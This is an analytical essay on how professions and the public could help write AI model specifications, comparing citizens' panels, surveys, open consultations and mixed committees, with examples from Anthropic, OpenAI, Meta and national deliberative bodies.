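A patient might want a sick note for an illness he doesn't have. A good doctor refuses, and the patient would probably want doctors in general to refuse such requests. A rule for medical AI could draw on this shared understanding of a doctor's role without combining every patient's individual wishes. The October revision of the Model Spec partly does this by telling models to follow relevant professional norms, but the professions and the people they serve have no part in deciding which norms are relevant.

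Getting everyone to agree would be harder. If "agreed" means unanimous, every stakeholder has a veto, including a company content with its current rules. The proposal also has to deal with chatbots that change roles mid-conversation. For example, a user may ask for help with a letter to her insurer, then ask what the diagnosis in it means.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the age of foundation models* that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a general-purpose model, because its possible uses and harms are too numerous to discuss. Participation is easier for a single product, but a hospital network with thirty AI tools would have to repeat it for each one. They therefore propose a layer between the general model and the product, which they call the "subfloor". People in a field such as clinical care, finance or journalism would develop norms, governance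 and technical resources there for many products to use.

Nurses and patients can discuss how software should explain a test result more easily than how an AI should balance honesty against harm. But setting rules for the software does not give them control over the underlying model. If the model's training data described women's heart symptoms poorly, a medical group could write an excellent rule that the model would still apply badly.

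### What a medical chapter might contain

Suppose that physicians, nurses, patients and developers used this approach to write a medical chapter for a company's specification. They could start from HealthBench, whose subjects include emergencies, missing information and uncertainty. The drug doses discussed earlier would need a clause, and so would cases like these:

| Possible clause | Who would have most to say | Possible conflict with general rules |
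|---|---|---|
| If a user describes signs of a stroke, tell her to call an ambulance before answering her question | Emergency physicians | Following what the user asked for |
| Ask about pregnancy or existing illness when the advice depends on it | Family doctors and patients | Collecting as little private information as possible |
| Explain a frightening test result plainly, but ask before giving the odds of survival | Cancer patients and oncologists | Being open about what the model knows |
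| Make sure a patient who refuses treatment understands the consequences, then respect her choice | Patients and nurses | Preventing harm |

The clause on test results shows why clinicians alone should not write the chapter. A woman pastes in her biopsy report, which names a cancer, and asks what it means before her doctor has called. Oncologists might want the model to say little until the doctor can explain, because estimating her survival requires tests she has not had yet. Patients who have been through this might reply that a vague answer would frighten her more and send her to a worse source. A compromise would be to name the disease, explain what the report can't show, and let her decide whether to hear any statistics.

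In OpenAI's present system, the chapter's authority would depend on where someone put it. A hospital could add it to the instructions for its own app, where it would override many of the Spec's defaults but none of its firm limits. A medical association could also adapt the Spec itself, because OpenAI released the version described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* for anyone to reuse. In ChatGPT, which the woman is more likely to be using at that hour, only OpenAI could adopt the chapter. OpenAI meant the released version to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request, so a chapter that added a reason would require changing the general text.

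Someone would also have to decide which questions count as medical. If the medical group decided, it might claim questions about diet, sleep and grief, much as North Carolina's dentists claimed tooth whitening. The company, given the same power, could label an awkward question "wellness" and apply its own rules. The group and the company could instead ask a small panel with an independent chair to settle disputes about scope. The panel could also hear conflicts between the medical rules and the general rules, and publish its reasons. It might find that a model can honestly ask whether users want survival odds before giving them, but can't honestly deny that the figures exist. The company could still reject a ruling if it publicly explained why.

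### Why companies keep the final say

The strongest reason to leave the decision to the company is that it is legally responsible for its products. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has combined cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. A plaintiff who blamed a rule for a death would still sue OpenAI, even if a panel of psychiatrists had voted for that rule. The boiler case supports this argument, because the engineering society was liable for a letter that volunteers from other firms had arranged.

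This is a good argument against giving outsiders a binding vote, but a weak one against requiring the company to answer them. Hospitals are liable for their patients' care and still follow guidelines that professional bodies write. A written refusal to follow a psychiatrist's warning could be used against the company in court, but plaintiffs in American courts can often obtain a company's internal emails anyway, so a public reply would add only some risk. Knowing it would have to defend its reply might also lead the company to a better decision.

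In content moderation, Meta's Oversight Board, whose members are not Meta employees, makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. The board can also recommend rule changes, and Meta has committed to responding publicly within 60 days. Meta rejects some recommendations, and in January 2025 it announced major policy changes without consulting the board. Still, the arrangement shows that a large company can give reasons to outsiders on a deadline without losing control of its rules.

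The need to act quickly is a better reason for a company to keep control in an emergency than in routine work. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported in October 2025. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model's answers to these users should be able to fix it without waiting for a committee to meet.

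Most revisions are less urgent. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, which usually leaves time for consultation. It worked with its 170 clinicians over a few months, and Microsoft allowed six weeks for comments. The European committee's delays are a poor guide because a panel that advises by a fixed date does not have to reach consensus. In an emergency, OpenAI could change the rule immediately and have clinicians review it within a month.

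Companies also have reason to want a coherent document. OpenAI tries to keep its rules fully consistent, and several outside groups could easily introduce contradictions. A medical chapter might tell an AI agent to keep a patient's diagnosis private, while an insurance chapter told it to disclose everything relevant to a claim. An agent filing a health insurance claim would be subject to both. Somebody has to edit the whole text, and the company is in the best position to do it.

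But a single editor can work with many authors. Dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Spec, and the company was pleasantly surprised at how often they reached consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. Consensus would be harder to reach with outsiders, who do not share an employer or its interests. Still, outsiders such as oncologists and cancer patients could supply many difficult cases, which might improve the Spec where it is weakest. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on such cases.

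Specifications that are each coherent can also differ between companies. The woman with the biopsy report might get her survival odds from one chatbot and a suggestion to wait for her doctor from another. If every company wrote its own medical chapter, a patients' charity would have to follow five or more sets of drafts, with the same shortage of staff that limited Australia's consumer federation. If companies shared a chapter, the charity would need only one delegation, but a mistake in one clause would affect every chatbot that adopted it.

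## Citizens' panels, surveys and open consultation as alternatives

A company that wants to know what patients think of its medical rules could ask them directly instead of negotiating with a charity. It could invite comments from anyone, survey a sample of patients, or bring together a small group chosen by lot to study the question. None of these methods requires anyone to decide which organisation represents patients.

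The methods differ in who takes part. An open consultation draws replies from people who know about it and have time to respond. A survey firm recruits people until its sample resembles the population in age, income and other traits. Organisers of a citizens' panel usually start from a random list. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a panel of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland who made 20 proposals. The centre says their selection began with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. Because people can decline an invitation, those who come are probably more interested in the subject than the general population.

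Random selection also tends to miss small groups. If 1% of adults use a screen reader, a panel of 40 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A survey of 1,000 would include about ten, too few to have much effect on the overall results. Organisers who want to know how hiring software treats screen reader users have to invite some as witnesses or recruit more of them as participants.

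Somebody also has to turn what participants say into a rule.

| Method | What participants produce | What others still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Comments, usually on a finished draft | Decide which comments justify a change |
| Survey | Votes or rankings on questions that someone else chose | Infer a general rule from the answers |
| Citizens' panel | Recommendations, with reasons | Put them into legal or technical language |

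### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

The fullest published account of this work is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into technology. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had problems with its data. This excluded people who know little about AI but may still be affected by it.

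Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements, and participants added 1,127. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that a constitution could not change, 275 remained. One rejected statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 could not do. An AI agent with an email account could, so the statement would now be worth considering.

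To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into groups who voted alike, and found two. They then multiplied together the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

For example, if group A is twice the size of group B, a statement with 95% support in A and 70% in B has 87% support overall but scores 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would go into the constitution, although slightly more people agreed with the first. Like chamber voting, the formula stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one.

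*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is fair, since the 14% who disagreed in each group would have to live with the second statement. The process also groups people by opinion rather than need, so blind participants who disagreed about everything else would not form a group, and the formula would give them no special protection.

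Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by its own staff. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly preferred the staff-written model on harmlessness.

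These results show that the choice of constitution affected the model, but not that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and a specification is hardest to write where its principles conflict. For example, nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and kind, but that does not settle what it should tell a woman who has just pasted in her biopsy report.

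Little of the public constitution reached Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the experiment, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Anthropic for adopting only one even though it had acknowledged how little the two constitutions overlapped. The researchers had told participants that their rules would train a chatbot, and the rules did train an experimental one, but a participant might reasonably have expected them to have more effect.

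### OpenAI's survey of over 1,000 people

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and had the model use it to rank the same answers.

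OpenAI reports that people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. It might have agreed with people fairly often without any Spec. Running the ranker again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement was due to the rules.

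OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In one method a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and in another a model did so automatically. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Proposals then went through internal review, where staff also considered safety policy and practical limits. The main results, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which summarises OpenAI's research, were these:

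| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making clear that the rule on political content for a broad audience applies whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

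OpenAI adopted the change that fitted its existing policy and held back the two that would have allowed more. The survey is therefore weak evidence of responsiveness, although the company may have been right about tailored political content. Participants considered one request at a time and were not asked about a campaign sending a different message to each of a million voters. OpenAI also did not ask participants about its final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views.

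In January 2026 OpenAI released the reasons people had given. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned them into about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. They also made a shorter version, usually with four compatible criteria per request. In a follow-up study with 982 people, the criteria correctly predicted which of two answers a given person preferred a little over 60% of the time. They matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about three-quarters of pairs.

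One request came from an imaginary manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold him. The shorter version includes neither criterion, so it omits the question on which a rule-writer most needs guidance.

This may explain why researchers disagree about how much the public agrees. In the 2023 experiment, the median statement divided people about as much as an 87.5% to 12.5% vote. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses a different set of people's conversations with chatbots, concludes that a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". People can easily agree that an AI should be respectful and still disagree about what it should say to that manager.

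### Citizens' panels on AI in 2025 and 2026

Panel members have time to hear arguments that survey participants miss. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in an online forum backed by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit groups had checked the materials for balance, and some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions.

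Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical or financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's culture, not guess it from location or language. A company could write either finding directly into a model specification. However, neither Meta's account nor Stanford's names a product or rule that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and a company has no reason to change if it hears only support for what it is already doing. Stanford planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

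Governments and universities have also held public deliberations on AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions. The organisers compared participants' views with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that might have happened anyway. A Swiss assembly organised by a university centre called for privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre can publish a report but cannot make anyone follow it.

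California's consultation was much more ambitious. In May 2026 the state opened it to every resident through Engaged California, a programme that officials had first used after the Los Angeles fires. Support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where AI can be used safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The governor said in October that the findings would help guide policy. It is too early to say whether they will, and it is hard to see how anyone could check, because California had already passed several AI laws and might have passed a new one on accountability without the consultation.

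The Collective Intelligence Project also runs regular international surveys on AI. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that organisations including Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. In one result, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, though they might answer differently after a weekend of discussion.

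Other proposals have not yet led to a meeting. A committee of Ireland's parliament recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, a recommendation repeated in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar proposal for a permanent British assembly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that attempts to make AI alignment democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although large companies have clearly explored them.

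### How much of the French climate convention became policy

Panels on other subjects have a longer record. The best known is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. Lawyers helped them put their ideas into legal form. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The members made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

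What happened to the rest depends on who is counting.

| Who counted | Carried out in full | Carried out in part or by another measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, 2021 | No separate figure | No separate figure | More than 100 of 146 (about 70%) |
| Reporterre, an environmental news site, March 2021 | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Alina Averchenkova, Arnaud Koehl and Graham Smith, 2024 | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |

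The totals differ partly because Reporterre counted before parliament passed the main climate law in July 2021. The bigger difficulty is how to count proposals that the government weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which exempted many of the routes the citizens wanted to end. A minister could count that proposal as carried out even if members of the convention saw it as a defeat. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

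Even the lower figures are respectable for a body with no formal power. They are also much better than one principle out of a whole constitution, though proposals and principles are not really comparable. None of the counts measures how much the convention changed, because ministers may already have planned some of the measures. The convention cost more than €5 million, over thirteen times what the European trade unions receive each year for all their work on standards, so no standards committee could hold one for every clause.

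### Do people accept a panel's decisions?

In a 2023 study in the *European Journal of Political Research*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 people in Belgium different accounts of how a decision was made. People supported the political system more when the government had consulted a citizens' panel and adopted its recommendations than when politicians had decided by themselves. But when the government had consulted a panel and ignored it, support was lower than if there had been no panel. A company that announces a panel and then ignores its recommendations might therefore have done better not to hold one.

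Researchers have seldom compared a citizens' panel directly with a committee of interest groups. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2023, in which Anne Rasmussen and Stefanie Reher found that people considered a decision more legitimate when a balanced range of groups had taken part than when one side had dominated. This suggests that reserved seats could gain some of the same acceptance if outsiders believed the balance was real. The dispute over who sits on the European AI committee shows how hard it can be to convince them of that.

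Comparisons with experts are also fairly indirect. Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson ran a field experiment in Swedish schools, published in 2012, in which classes reached a decision in different ways. Pupils accepted the result most readily when they had voted on it themselves, and less readily when representatives or experts had decided for them. A citizens' panel gives its own members that experience, but for everyone else it is another group deciding on their behalf. In a German experiment, Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger found that people preferred such panels to advise rather than decide, and that whether they liked the outcome also mattered a good deal.

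Real votes are a harder test than hypothetical ones. In 2005 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia proposed a new electoral system, and 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. Two years later, only 36.9% of Ontario voters supported a similar assembly's proposal. Both assemblies had randomly selected members who studied the issue for months, but this did not guarantee public approval. Ontario's voters may have disliked the proposal itself, or never heard how the assembly had reached it.

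### Who sets the question, and who answers the call for comments

An interest group would find it hard to pack a citizens' panel because the members are chosen by lot. The steel producers who brought 230 new voters to a meeting about plastic conduit could not have done so if the association had chosen its voters this way. Panel members also serve only temporarily, so they have less reason than a career regulator to please a future employer.

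The organiser has far more power, because it chooses the question and the witnesses and decides what happens to the answer. A company that organises a panel on its own products controls all three. Meta says the guiding questions of the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will deploy agents. Participants could ask for safeguards, but the forum was not designed to find out whether they would prefer companies to wait. In OpenAI's survey, the company chose the requests, generated the possible answers, built the ranker and reviewed the proposals. Neither company weakened a public rule, so this is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's stricter test. But because the companies had this control, the results cannot show what people would have said if another organiser had asked them.

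Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a world citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could choose its own questions, but nobody would be obliged to act on its answers. In the German-speaking community of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens has chosen the subjects for citizens' panels since 2019, and the regional parliament has to debate the panels' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. An AI company could let a similar council choose the subject of its next consultation, though the company would have to accept subjects it would rather avoid.

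In open comment procedures, the organiser cannot choose who replies, but the replies come mostly from people with money at stake. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined nearly 1,700 comments on about 30 rules from four US federal agencies, from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments, and public-interest groups sent about 6%. The researchers recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation, then checked which way the final rule had moved. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other commenters.

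Business comments may have contained better evidence, in which case the agencies were right to listen, but charities could hardly have matched it without the staff to produce it. The study also left out rules that attracted very large numbers of comments, and agencies may be less accommodating to business when the public is watching. Most AI standards are more like the rules it covered, since few people outside the industry will comment on a clause about test data.

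The number of comments in an open consultation can be misleading because many may be fake. When the US communications regulator proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted more than 7.7 million. Language models can now word every fake comment differently, which removes the easiest way to spot them. A company that takes public comments on its specification would be wise to judge them by their reasons and ignore the totals.

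### Citizens who sit with politicians

The simplest way to get a panel's advice acted on is to include decision-makers as members. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met from December 2012 to early 2014, had 66 citizens chosen to mirror the population, 33 politicians and an independent chair. The government set eight subjects and the members added two. Unlike the senators on Ireland's vocational panels, the citizens were not chosen by politicians.

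Ireland's Constitutional Convention included both politicians and citizens, which raised the worry that the politicians would dominate. David Farrell and colleagues later found little sign that they had, although the politicians were slightly more liberal than the citizens. On same-sex marriage, members heard from gay rights groups and the Catholic bishops, and 79% voted to recommend it. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved it in a referendum. On the same day, 73% of voters rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. The convention also voted by 85% to strengthen economic and social rights in the constitution, but no referendum followed. The politicians' presence helped some proposals advance, but the government still chose which ones to put to voters.

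The parliament of the Brussels region has used similar mixed committees since 2021, each with 45 citizens and 15 members of the parliament. The first committee discussed 5G mobile networks. At the end, the citizens vote in secret and the politicians vote in public, so voters can see which politicians went against the citizens' advice.

This model would not transfer easily to a company. A politician on a panel answers to voters, while a developer's employee answers to her employer. She would also know far more about the product than the citizens, who would keep turning to her for the facts even if she did not mean to dominate. She would be more useful as a witness who answers the citizens' questions and leaves before they deliberate.

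### Interests as witnesses, citizens as judges

*Democratising AI* recommends that stakeholders give evidence and a representative sample of the public decide. Oregon has used a similar arrangement since 2010. A panel of about two dozen voters hears campaigners for and against a ballot measure, questions them, and writes a page of findings that the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. Each side has good reason to expose the other's weak arguments, so fairness depends less on the organisers.

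This approach would suit the choice between the two bias tests for hiring software, equal error rates or equal selection rates, because engineers cannot calculate which is fairer. A standards committee could measure how each test would affect real applicants. Vendors, employers, unions and disability groups would then put their cases to a panel of 50 people chosen by lot. Any of these groups could propose a third test, so that the committee did not control the list of options. The panel would choose a test and give its reasons. Engineers would write the clause, and a few panel members would check that it matched the panel's decision.

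The European Commission already has the means to run such a panel. In November 2026 it received the proposals of a European Citizens' Panel on democratic resilience (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*). About 150 citizens took part over three months and made 23 recommendations (AiSeek, *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience*, 2026). Three months is short compared with the delays in the European AI standards, and the panel could work while the engineers drafted everything else.

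Most of a standard is harder to divide this way. Dozens of small technical choices, such as how many applicants to test or how large a difference to tolerate, could make the panel's preferred test easy to pass. A vendor's engineer would know which choices mattered, but the committee would make them after the panel had finished its work. A union or disability group with a place on the committee could watch for choices that weaken the test and, if necessary, ask to reconvene the panel.
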